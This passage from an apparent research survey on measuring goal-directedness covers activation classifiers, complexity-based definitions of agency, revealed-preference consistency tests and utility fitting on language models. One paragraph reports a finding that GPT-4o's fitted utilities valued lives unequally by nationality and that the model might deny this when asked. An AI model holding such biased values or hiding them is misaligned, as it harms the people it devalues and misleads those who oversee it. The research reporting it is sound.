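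The result also depends on how sparse rewards are defined. An earlier forum post, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, defined them as rewards only on the states where the game ends. Taxis trained on the game's normal reward then looked sparsely rewarded, at least until about 10,000 episodes of training, after which the rating declined. The later paper defined them as rewards on a random 1% of states, and the same kind of taxi looked densely rewarded however long it trained. With rewards on 10% of states instead, the ratings moved back towards sparse.

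Part of the difficulty is that nobody has an agreed list of which policies are goal-directed and which are not. Xu and Rivera do not want to use task performance as a substitute, because that would assume that training produces goal-directed systems, which they hope to test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from performance by comparing how well a model does with the best it could do given its own abilities. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use of those abilities scores 1. This method requires a known task, so it cannot supply the list when the goal is unknown.

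### Sparse and dense training of Llama-2-7B

The last experiment uses Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. A language model has too many possible situations for anyone to draw its policy from random reward functions, so Xu and Rivera replace the two kinds of reward with two kinds of training signal. A model learns from a text by predicting each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its loss on a token is the negative log-probability it gave to that token. Dense training averages the loss over all tokens in the text, while sparse training uses only one or ten tokens, chosen at random.

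They fine-tuned copies of the model in both ways on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their *activations*, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a text. They then tested the classifier on copies fine-tuned on Orca-Math, a different set of mathematics problems. It gave the highest probability of sparse training to the one-token models, a lower one to the ten-token models and the lowest to the dense ones. This order held even when the classifier had been trained only on ten-token and dense models. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, where guessing would give 50%.

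They also tried a model trained by direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They regard this as sparse because each text gets one signal, and the classifier classified it as sparse about 66% of the time. They describe the result as tentative.

The transfer from one data set to the other suggests that the classifier detected a real difference between the two kinds of training. It is much less clear that the difference has to do with goals. In a decision process, a sparse reward function is a different goal from a dense one and usually has different optimal policies. Here the tokens are chosen at random, so the expected loss on one token is just the average loss over the whole text. Both kinds of training push the model towards predicting every token well, and the sparse kind does it with a noisier signal. (One passage in the appendix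 describes the sparse loss as covering the last tokens, which would be a different objective, but the code and the figure captions specify random ones.)

The classifier may therefore have detected how noisy the training was, or how far the model had moved from its starting point. Fine-tuning can leave marks unrelated to goals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the subject of the training data, such as baking or risky investments. Xu and Rivera warn that their classifier may have overfitted to features of the fine-tuning process. A useful control would be to fine-tune densely for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate. If the classifier classified those models as sparse, it would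 be measuring the amount of training.

### Looking for tasks in the weights of small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such classifier could work, because systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal machinery. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in this way.

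Other researchers have also used a network's weights to identify what it was trained on. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 image classifiers and could predict from the weights, with fairly high accuracy, which of five data sets a network had learned from. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used five simple machines and, for each, 1,000 networks that had learned to imitate it. Three of the four standard classifiers identified the machine at least 99% of the time. With 100 machines that were more complicated, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. But when Clemens tried to detect a hidden change to a machine's behaviour, the classifiers did no better than chance for one of the five machines. A null result for one pair of tasks is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

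Raw weights are also awkward to examine, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) points out that standard classifiers don't explicitly account for this. The problem was worse if the linear networks had hidden layers, because infinitely many combinations of weights multiply out to the same function.

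Xu and Rivera's Llama experiment largely avoids this difficulty because all their models started from the same copy of Llama-2-7B, so a given neuron probably plays a similar role in each. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much a shared starting point can help. They predicted which classes of images had been used to fine-tune a network. For one architecture, accuracy rose from 91% with the raw weights to 97% when they subtracted the original weights or a learned reference point close to them.

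Activations are also more informative than the null result might suggest. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that for certain smooth networks, hidden activations almost always determine every weight if they are recorded on slightly more inputs than the widest layer has neurons. The activations of these networks therefore contain the information, but a simple classifier may not find it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B recovered the approximate position of the goal in a grid and some of the moves the model was planning. The prompt already showed where the goal was, so recovering its position does not by itself prove that the model was pursuing it.

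Rajcic and Søgaard also used their probes to try to tell two goals apart, whereas Xu and Rivera want to measure how goal-directed a system is, whatever its goal. A classifier could fail completely at the first task and still do well at the second if systems with different goals share something that aimless systems lack. The objection about different machinery is stronger when the systems do not share an origin. Xu and Rivera tested their classifier only on relatives of the model it was trained on, and they acknowledge that they have not shown it would work on another type of model.

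## Penalising complicated goals

A utility function made to fit a long policy is also long, because it has to contain the policy. An observer can admit every utility function that a computer could evaluate and penalise each one for its description length, instead of excluding the made-to-fit functions from the candidate family. In the pen of nine squares, specifying which square has the cheese takes about 3 bits, while listing an approved move for every square takes 18 bits, at two bits a move.

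### Weights that halve with every bit

In the universal form of the agents-versus-devices test that Orseau and colleagues describe, the observer fixes a programming language, and the device mixture contains every device that a program can compute. A device with a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a variant of the *Solomonoff prior*, which spreads probability over all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent mixture weights reward functions in the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, starts from the Solomonoff prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The universal test amounts to running AIXI backwards, because it infers reward functions from actions.

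This penalty applies only once, however long the record, like the penalty for not knowing which of the four balloons was the target. It therefore cannot by itself exclude goals tailored to the record. If a mouse circles the pen, the function that rewards exactly its moves incurs a penalty of 18 bits but predicts each move 2 bits better than chance, which offsets the penalty after nine moves. The only reason this function doesn't make the mouse look like an agent is that the device mixture contains the same list of moves at about the same length, so neither explanation can gain a large advantage over the other.

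Genuine goals run into the same difficulty. One of the programs in the device mixture is an *interpreter*, which reads a reward function, works out the best actions and takes them. It turns any description of an agent into a description of a device that is longer by a fixed number of bits, *c*. Therefore

M(device) ≥ 2^(−*c*) × M(agent),

and with equal priors the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^*c* to 1. This ceiling is the same for a mouse and a chess champion. In a programming language with a built-in command for planning, *c* would be only a few bits, and no behaviour could provide strong evidence of a goal.

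### Charging for computing time

An interpreter may be short, but planning takes many steps. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest that the prior for devices should be Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which penalises programs for long running times as well as for length. Devices that have to plan then get less weight, and the ceiling becomes much less restrictive. The speed prior is also computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior.

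This remedy shifts the comparison in the opposite direction. The agent mixture finds the best actions with the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for planning, and is not penalised for the time this takes. If any device can be rewritten as an agent with a goal tailored to its behaviour, the rewritten version also avoids a penalty for computation, and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on goals, for example a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

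Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds one bit to a device's penalty, and that a 200-bit rule needs about a million steps to run. Its penalty as a device is then 220 bits. Rewritten as a goal, it would have a penalty of about 200 bits under the original weights, so "agent" would win by 20 bits. The heavier weighting doubles the goal's penalty to 400 bits, so "device" wins by 180. For a simple 20-bit goal, the penalty rises only to 40 bits, and "agent" can still win easily if the only devices that match it need a slow planner or a long list of moves. The factor of 2 is only an example. A factor of 1.5 would have given the same result for the 200-bit rule, but the classification of borderline systems could depend on which factor the observer picked.

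### How complicated a policy has to be to do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who is working on a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, uses description length in another way. Her definition does not depend on how well a goal predicts a system's actions, but on how complicated any policy must be to achieve the goal as well as the system does. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

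C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + *g*.

The prior ζ represents the system's supposed beliefs. It gives a probability for each possible next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy "does at least as well" if its expected utility is at least as high in the world that ζ describes. Kosoy's definition allows the system's beliefs to be mistaken, unlike the maximum-entropy score, which uses the actual environment.

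C(π′) and C(U) are the complexities of the rival policy and the utility function, in bits. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the system's supposed beliefs ζ depart from a universal prior ζ₀, which favours simple environments. This *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average loss in log-probability from predicting with ζ when the observations come from ζ₀. It is infinite for beliefs that give zero probability to something ζ₀ allows, so the definition excludes them. Without this term, an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the system expects disaster if it does anything else, as in the trivial explanations of McGregor and colleagues. Such beliefs have to contain the whole policy, so the penalty for them is about as large as the policy's complexity.

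Suppose the prior has a complexity of 30 bits, the utility function has 20, and the simplest policy that does as well as the system has 200. Then *g* = 200 − 30 − 20 = 150. The system's own policy may be more complex than 200 bits. If the system also had 1,000 bits of habits that made no difference to its success, it would still score 150 for this goal.

Suppose the system's own policy takes 200 bits to describe. The utility function that rewards exactly what the system does also takes about 200 bits, because it contains the policy. Even if the prior adds no bits, the difference is about zero, so the function gives no positive *g* and the observer can leave it in the family without harm.

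The 150 bits in the example depend on the programming language used to measure description length. Changing the language can shift a score by up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If the translator takes 500 bits, a score of 150 means little, but a score of a million hardly changes. Kosoy still regards this limited dependence as an advantage over an earlier intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. For some languages, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score repeats the same action for ever, because the prior gives a high probability that any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

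### Bounded and unbounded versions

Kosoy at first thought that the definition would be empty unless it took computation into account. "The best policy for U, given ζ" is itself a description of a policy, and it is only a few bits longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. This is the interpreter again. Her bounded version therefore represents each policy as a circuit that a program builds, and combines five costs:

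- the length of the program
- the time the program takes to build the circuit
- the memory the program needs
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time needed to run it
- the memory the circuit needs.

In machine-learning terms, building the circuit corresponds to training a system, and running it to using the trained system. The observer chooses how much weight to give each part of the penalty. The penalty uses the logarithms of times, so trying all combinations of *n* bits adds about as much to it as writing *n* bits into the program.

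She then noticed that an unbounded version also works. It measures complexity by description length alone and uses the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀. No program can compute the best policy for that prior, so "the best policy for U" no longer counts as a short program. AIXI has an infinite score in this version, because no computable policy does as well. Only an uncomputable policy can have an infinite score, so every real system's score is finite.

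Perfect play in a board game with 2^150 positions, roughly the size of chess, gets a different score in each version. A short program that examines every position plays perfectly. In the unbounded version, this program needs few bits beyond those for the rules and the aim of the game, which the prior and the utility function already contain. Perfect play therefore scores only the length of the search routine, perhaps a few hundred bits. In the bounded version, the search adds at least 150 bits if each doubling of time counts as one bit, or 1,500 if it counts as ten, unless some other method plays as well with fewer bits. A neural network with millions of weights scores no higher than this for perfect play, because the score depends only on the policy that plays equally well with the fewest bits.

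### The 2023 version

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a revised unbounded definition, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

*g*(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π, and K is description length. M is a programming language, and the system's assumed beliefs are the Solomonoff prior for that language. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M, so information they share counts only once. If the prior and the utility function in the earlier example shared 10 bits, *g* would be 160 instead of 150.

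A computable policy cannot score much more than its own description length. Kosoy suggests reading *g* as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Policies in small worlds therefore score low, because they have short descriptions. A fixed rule takes 18 bits for the pen and 80 for the 40 squares of CliffWorld, plus the instructions for reading the list. A mouse that takes the only optimal route to the cheese has the highest possible maximum-entropy score, but almost no goal-directed intelligence. The same goes for a thermostat. Rajcic and Søgaard wanted a measure to separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it, but *g* combines the two by design.

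Kosoy also considers a variant that replaces the simplest equally good policy with a probability. The observer draws a policy at random from a Solomonoff prior over policies, finds the probability that it does at least as well as the system, and takes the negative logarithm. If 2^20 policies of 200 bits each do equally well, this probability is at least 2^(−180), and the score falls by 20 bits or more. Another variant averages over all goals and priors instead of taking the best pair. Nobody has shown whether the three versions always agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers the original because she can show that, at any desired complexity, some policies use nearly all their bits for their goal. She could not show this for the variants.

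A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that some very capable agents might score low. For example, a program that approximates AIXI for a simple goal might consist of a 1,000-bit planning routine, a 20-bit utility function and a number that determines how long it may compute. Fast-growing functions such as Ackermann's can express an enormous number in a few bits, so the program can optimise its goal extremely thoroughly. But its description is little more than 1,000 bits long, and its score cannot be much higher than that. A more complicated goal would lengthen the program, but the penalty for the goal would probably cancel the gain.

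Kosoy accepted the point and said that she expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would include a penalty for computation, as her earlier bounded version does. Orseau and colleagues also penalise computation, for the same reason as Kosoy, which is that a planner can be a short program if the computation it uses is not counted.

### Wrapping a policy in a reward function

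Another commenter doubted that penalising complexity could work at all. A reward function built to fit a particular policy is just that policy inside a small wrapper, so it seems that every deterministic policy can be described as maximising reward with almost no added complexity.

Kosoy replied that this penalty is very large by her standard. The wrapped function is about as complex as the policy, so *g* is about zero. *g* is high only if the utility function is far simpler than the policy.

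The commenter then argued that this could never happen because the wrapper works in both directions, so any shorter way to write the reward function would also give a shorter way to write the policy. Kosoy answered that this holds for wrapped functions but not for all reward functions, and that a policy counts as intelligent when some other, simpler reward function justifies it.

Her answer is correct. Given a wrapped function, a program can find the policy's next move by trying each action and seeing which one the function rewards. This method doesn't work with the function "1 for checkmate, 0 otherwise", so the program has to search through the game, and the bounded version penalises that search.

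### The conjecture that intelligent agents have definite goals

Kosoy conjectured that highly goal-directed policies have nearly well-defined goals and beliefs. Suppose that a policy scores at least *g* for two pairs of utility function and prior, (U₁, ζ₁) and (U₂, ζ₂). The conjecture is that if *g* is high enough, the best policy for the second pair is also nearly the best for the first, even if the utility functions differ. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a level of *g* beyond which using the second pair's best policy instead of the first's loses at most ε in expected U₁, judged by ζ₁.

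She contrasted this with Stuart Armstrong's work. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes, he and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute a utility function to a system.

A commenter pointed out that even if the conjecture were true, an observer might be unable to tell which of two utility functions a system had, because both could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that her aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, not necessarily to recover the function itself. She also said that her formal statement was probably false, though a different version might be true.

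*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers the simpler case where the observer already knows the system's prior. The natural candidates for the system's goal are then the utility functions that give it the highest score, or close to it. Kosoy expects the highest-scoring utility function for a rock to change with the programming language, because there is no canonical way to assign a goal to a rock. She hopes it would be fairly stable for a policy with a very high score.

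Her new conjecture was that if one policy has the highest possible expected utility under the Solomonoff prior for two computable utility functions, then around any possible history one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A reader asked whether squaring a utility function might also leave the best policy unchanged. Squaring can change the best policy because it changes how gambles compare. For example, a certain utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.5 on average. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the gamble is better.

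The same reader objected that, in Go, making some bizarre losing position slightly worse should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because setting the utility to zero after any action the policy never takes leaves the policy optimal.

Another reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* constructed a counterexample from a policy that always takes the same action. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, this policy is optimal for two utility functions that both reward a long unbroken run of one observation but value its length differently. The policy is so simple that its score is close to zero, so the example does not contradict the idea that highly goal-directed policies have definite goals. The reader suspected that highly goal-directed policies have similar problems, but found it hard to construct an example.

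### Simple policies, random policies and the lack of experiments

A policy of always taking the same action is also a counterexample to the idea that a short description is a sign of a goal. This policy is among the easiest to describe, but a system that follows it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking the action if circumstances change. Kosoy's definition avoids the problem because a policy scores high only if it is complicated and its goal is simple.

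A policy can also be complex without scoring highly. A table of 10,000 moves, each chosen at random from four options, takes about 20,000 bits to write down, but there is probably no simple goal that only policies of similar length could achieve as well as the table does. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that policies generated by a coin-tossing program cannot, on average, score much higher than the program's own description length.

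The larger obstacle is that no program can calculate the description length of every object. An observer can show that an object has a short description by writing it down, but in general cannot prove that no shorter one exists. To establish the score of 150 in the example, someone would have to show that no policy of fewer than 200 bits does as well. It is much easier to show that the score for a particular goal is low, because one short policy that does equally well is enough. With the maximum-entropy search, it is easier to show that a score is high, because any goal the search finds gives a lower bound on the score.

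Comparing policies is difficult too. One reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested a short program that would try every simple machine up to a certain size and imitate the best, which would have limited how high such machines could score. Kosoy answered that the program could not tell which machine was best, because expected utility under the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable.

The bounded version is more tractable in principle. If the use of every resource is penalised, only finitely many policies have a total penalty below 200 bits, but there could be as many as 2^200 of them. Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating *g* as an open problem. Nobody seems to have published a score for any real system, or even for a gridworld, so the case for the definition still rests on its mathematical properties and on imagined examples.

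## Consistency tests from economics and their use on language models

For decades, economists have scored how well real buyers' choices fit a utility function, without knowing what that function is. They use *revealed-preference* theory, founded by Paul Samuelson in 1938, to infer what people want from what they buy. The tests need only a record of prices and purchases. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, researchers had tried these tests on shoppers, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons before anyone tried them on a language model.

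### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose a buyer has 10 coins to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and the buyer takes four apples and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes two apples and four pears. Each basket costs 10 on the day it is bought, but would have cost only 8 on the other day. If more fruit is always better, Monday's choice implies that the buyer prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite.

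The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such conflicts. One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the buyer chose it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such choices links the two. If basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, GARP requires that the buyer never chose Y when X was strictly cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some *well-behaved* utility function makes all of them optimal. Well-behaved means continuous, concave (extra units add less and less) and increasing. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem together with the inequalities that turn it into arithmetic. Give each purchase *t* a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of one more coin. A well-behaved function exists if these numbers can satisfy, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

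*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of basket *t* at those prices).

For the two baskets of fruit, this requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

The choices would not conflict if the buyer had instead taken 2.5 apples and 5 pears on Monday, and 5 apples and 2.5 pears on Tuesday. Each day, the chosen basket would still have cost 10 and the other 12.5. Both choices would be optimal for a buyer who maximises the number of apples times the number of pears. They would also be optimal, though tied with other baskets, for a buyer who maximises the smaller of 2 × apples + pears and apples + 2 × pears. Passing the test therefore proves that some goal fits the choices, but doesn't show which one. The test has to assume that more is better, because otherwise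 a function that values every basket equally would fit any choices.

### The cost efficiency index

Few buyers are perfectly consistent, so Afriat later proposed a graded measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*. It is the largest fraction *e* for which some well-behaved function U satisfies, for every purchase,

U(chosen basket) ≥ U(any basket costing at most *e* × the amount spent).

At *e* = 1 this is the ordinary test. A smaller *e* removes the more expensive alternatives from the comparison. In the fruit example, the rejected basket cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so the conflict disappears once the budgets shrink to 8, and the index is 0.8. Like the maximum-entropy score for a family, the index measures how well the best candidate fits, and the observer doesn't need to identify that candidate.

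*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the shortfall as the buyer wasting up to a fraction 1 − *e* of the budget. The fruit buyer could have bought the same two baskets for 16 coins instead of 20 by swapping the days, a saving of one fifth.

The buyer may not have wasted anything, though. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that poor optimisation and a change of preferences can produce the same violation. Someone who wanted mostly apples on Monday and mostly pears on Tuesday could have made the best choice both times and would still score 0.8. Orseau and colleagues allowed for such changes of goal, with a penalty for each switch, but Afriat's index counts them as mistakes.

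The index can also miss a conflict. If Tuesday's basket had been three apples and four pears, it would have cost exactly 10 coins on Monday. Monday's basket would still have been cheaper on Tuesday, at 8 coins against 11, so the purchases violate GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, however small, the buyer can no longer afford Tuesday's basket on Monday. The conflict disappears, and the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and buyers spend their whole budget.

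### How often random choices pass

A high index means little if random choices would also produce one. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate buyers who pick a random point on each budget line and see how many fail. In the fruit example, a buyer fails if Monday's basket contains at least 3⅓ apples and Tuesday's contains at least 3⅓ pears. Each condition holds for a third of the possible baskets, so a random buyer fails with probability 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9. Even for a buyer who never errs, a pass is only ln(9/8) = 0.12 nats of evidence against random choice.

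More budgets make the test stricter if the budgets cross. If only the total budget changed and prices stayed the same, anyone who spent the whole budget would pass. Chen and colleagues used 25 budgets with random prices, and 99.9% of their simulated random buyers violated GARP. A random buyer therefore has about a 0.1% chance of passing, which is a surprisal of about 6.9 nats.

People's scores also depend on the test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports on an earlier experiment where 154 people made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the mean index was 0.870. The people in Chen and colleagues' experiment, who made 25 choices between two goods, averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Part of the difference probably comes from the first test being harder. Aguiar and Kashaev cite a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues, which found that the index is highly sensitive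 to how researchers design the measurement, so an index of 0.95 in one experiment does not mean the same as 0.95 in another.

### Inconsistent buyers and wrong families

Researchers who want to predict purchases usually fit a narrower family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters. If the fit is poor, the buyer may be inconsistent, or the family may not contain anything like the buyer's goal. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, measure how far the ranking revealed by the purchases disagrees with the ranking given by the best function in the family. A 2014 draft by Halevy and colleagues describes how to split this misfit:

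misfit of the family = inconsistency + misspecification.

Inconsistency is the misfit that would remain under any well-behaved function, and misspecification is the extra misfit from using a narrower family of functions. The draft uses an index by Hal Varian that can shrink each budget by a different amount, but Afriat's index, which applies the same fraction to every budget, is enough to show the idea.

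Suppose a family of functions values each apple at one fixed rate and each pear at another. For the fruit buyer with an index of 0.8, the best-fitting function in this family values apples and pears equally, so only the total of six fruits matters. Six pears would have cost 6 coins on Monday, which gives the family an index of 0.6 and a misfit of 0.4. Of this misfit, 0.2 is inconsistency, because no well-behaved function does better than 0.8, and the other 0.2 is misspecification. If the family had also included the function that multiplies the number of apples by the number of pears, the misfit would have been 0.2, all of it inconsistency, because an equally good basket would have cost at least 8 coins on Monday.

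Economists can also compare several families in this way. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defines the index for any stated family, and *Ever since Ellsberg* uses successively narrower families to find which assumption about choice under uncertainty accounts for most of the misfit.

Separating inconsistency from misspecification would be useful for measuring goal-directedness, since a low maximum-entropy score may mean either that a system pursues its goal weakly or that the family of utility functions leaves its goal out. The separation works for purchases because some patterns of purchases don't fit any function in even the widest family, all well-behaved utility functions. But any behaviour fits some utility function over histories of actions, so if the family included all of these, inconsistency would always be zero and all misfit would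 count as misspecification.

### Consistency without steering

A program that always spends half its money on each good has an index of 1 at any prices, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. Orseau and colleagues would call it a device with a one-line rule. It never has to work out how to bring about an outcome, because a buyer simply gets the basket it chooses. The test is also much weaker than the interventions of Kenton and colleagues, because changing the prices changes which baskets the buyer can afford but not what happens when it chooses one.

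The candidate functions here assign utility to the choice itself, and goals of that kind let any behaviour pass the gridworld tests. The economists' test still excludes some behaviour because one function has to fit the choices at every budget and assign more utility to larger amounts. A high index is therefore evidence that the system has a stable ranking of the options on offer, but not that it would work to get the ones it ranks highest.

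Andrews also warns AI developers that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible aims. He suggests using the shortfall, 1 − *e*, as a penalty in training. A model trained that way could score close to 1 without having any goal beyond the test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

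### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen and colleagues published the first such test of a language model in 2023. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker with 100 points to divide between two goods. The goods were either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The test in each of these four domains had 25 budgets, and they ran each test 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in total. They also gave the tasks to 347 people, split among the standard version and two variants.

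| Domain | People | GPT, standard version | GPT, prices restated | GPT, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT satisfied GARP exactly in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the domain. The last two columns show that it was less consistent when the format changed. One variant stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" of a good instead of the units that one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the average index fell in every domain, and in the social task GPT tended to buy more of whichever payment was more expensive. In the other variant, GPT had to pick one of eleven baskets from the budget line. People's scores also fell in some domains, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that when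 the format was unfamiliar, GPT fell back on common phrases in its training text, such as an equal split.

Their estimates of GPT's preferences are another reason for caution. In each domain, they fitted a function with two parameters: a weight on one good and a curvature that sets how readily the buyer swaps one good for the other. GPT's weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four domains, and its curvature between 0.46 and 0.52. It apparently valued a stranger's money about as much as its own, and meat about as much as tomatoes. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and their curvatures from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT's near-identical numbers look more like the result of a single arithmetic rule for dividing points than of four sets of preferences.

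*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) later ran the risk and social tasks on versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. All four did significantly better than random choice. Llama did worse than people in the risk task, while Qwen did better than people in the social one. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency. He also notes that tests with two goods and few budgets, like the 2023 one, may miss violations that a richer test would find.

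*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the index to moral questions, which have no prices. Models answered the same survey repeatedly, each time with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers. A model revealed a preference when it chose one answer while another was available.

### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences without using budgets. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

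To these answers they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. Like a soft-optimal policy, this allows for mistakes and makes them rarer when more is at stake. The family is very wide, with two free numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit on comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

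The fit was better for larger language models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

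In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value things as means to an end. They described 20 situations in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two final outcomes, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting points more closely matched what the chances of reaching each outcome would justify. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This test bears more directly on goals than the absence of preference cycles does, but the models still only ranked descriptions.

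Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

The maximum-entropy measure would support a narrower conclusion. It gives a system a score of zero for anything the system cannot affect, and naming an option in these tests does not make the outcome happen. The models would therefore score zero for the outcomes themselves and could score highly only for goals about which outcome they name.

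### Do the utilities guide anything else?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities motivate a model to work harder. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked the models to write translations, essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Panels of three language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

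In 8,400 comparisons, the entry with the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were able to write better, since they produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time when simply urged to make an effort. They didn't ignore the stakes entirely, because when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no stated cause.

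Zhou and Ackerman also found that models did no better with high-ranked outcomes than with no outcome. This counters the objection that even the low-ranked outcomes were mostly good, since three of the four areas concerned lives saved. Their result is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives, though a preference could still guide choices without affecting effort. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

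*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one it chose, so the choice had a real consequence. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also nearly always preferred questions that called for the kind of reflective essay they write when free to write anything.

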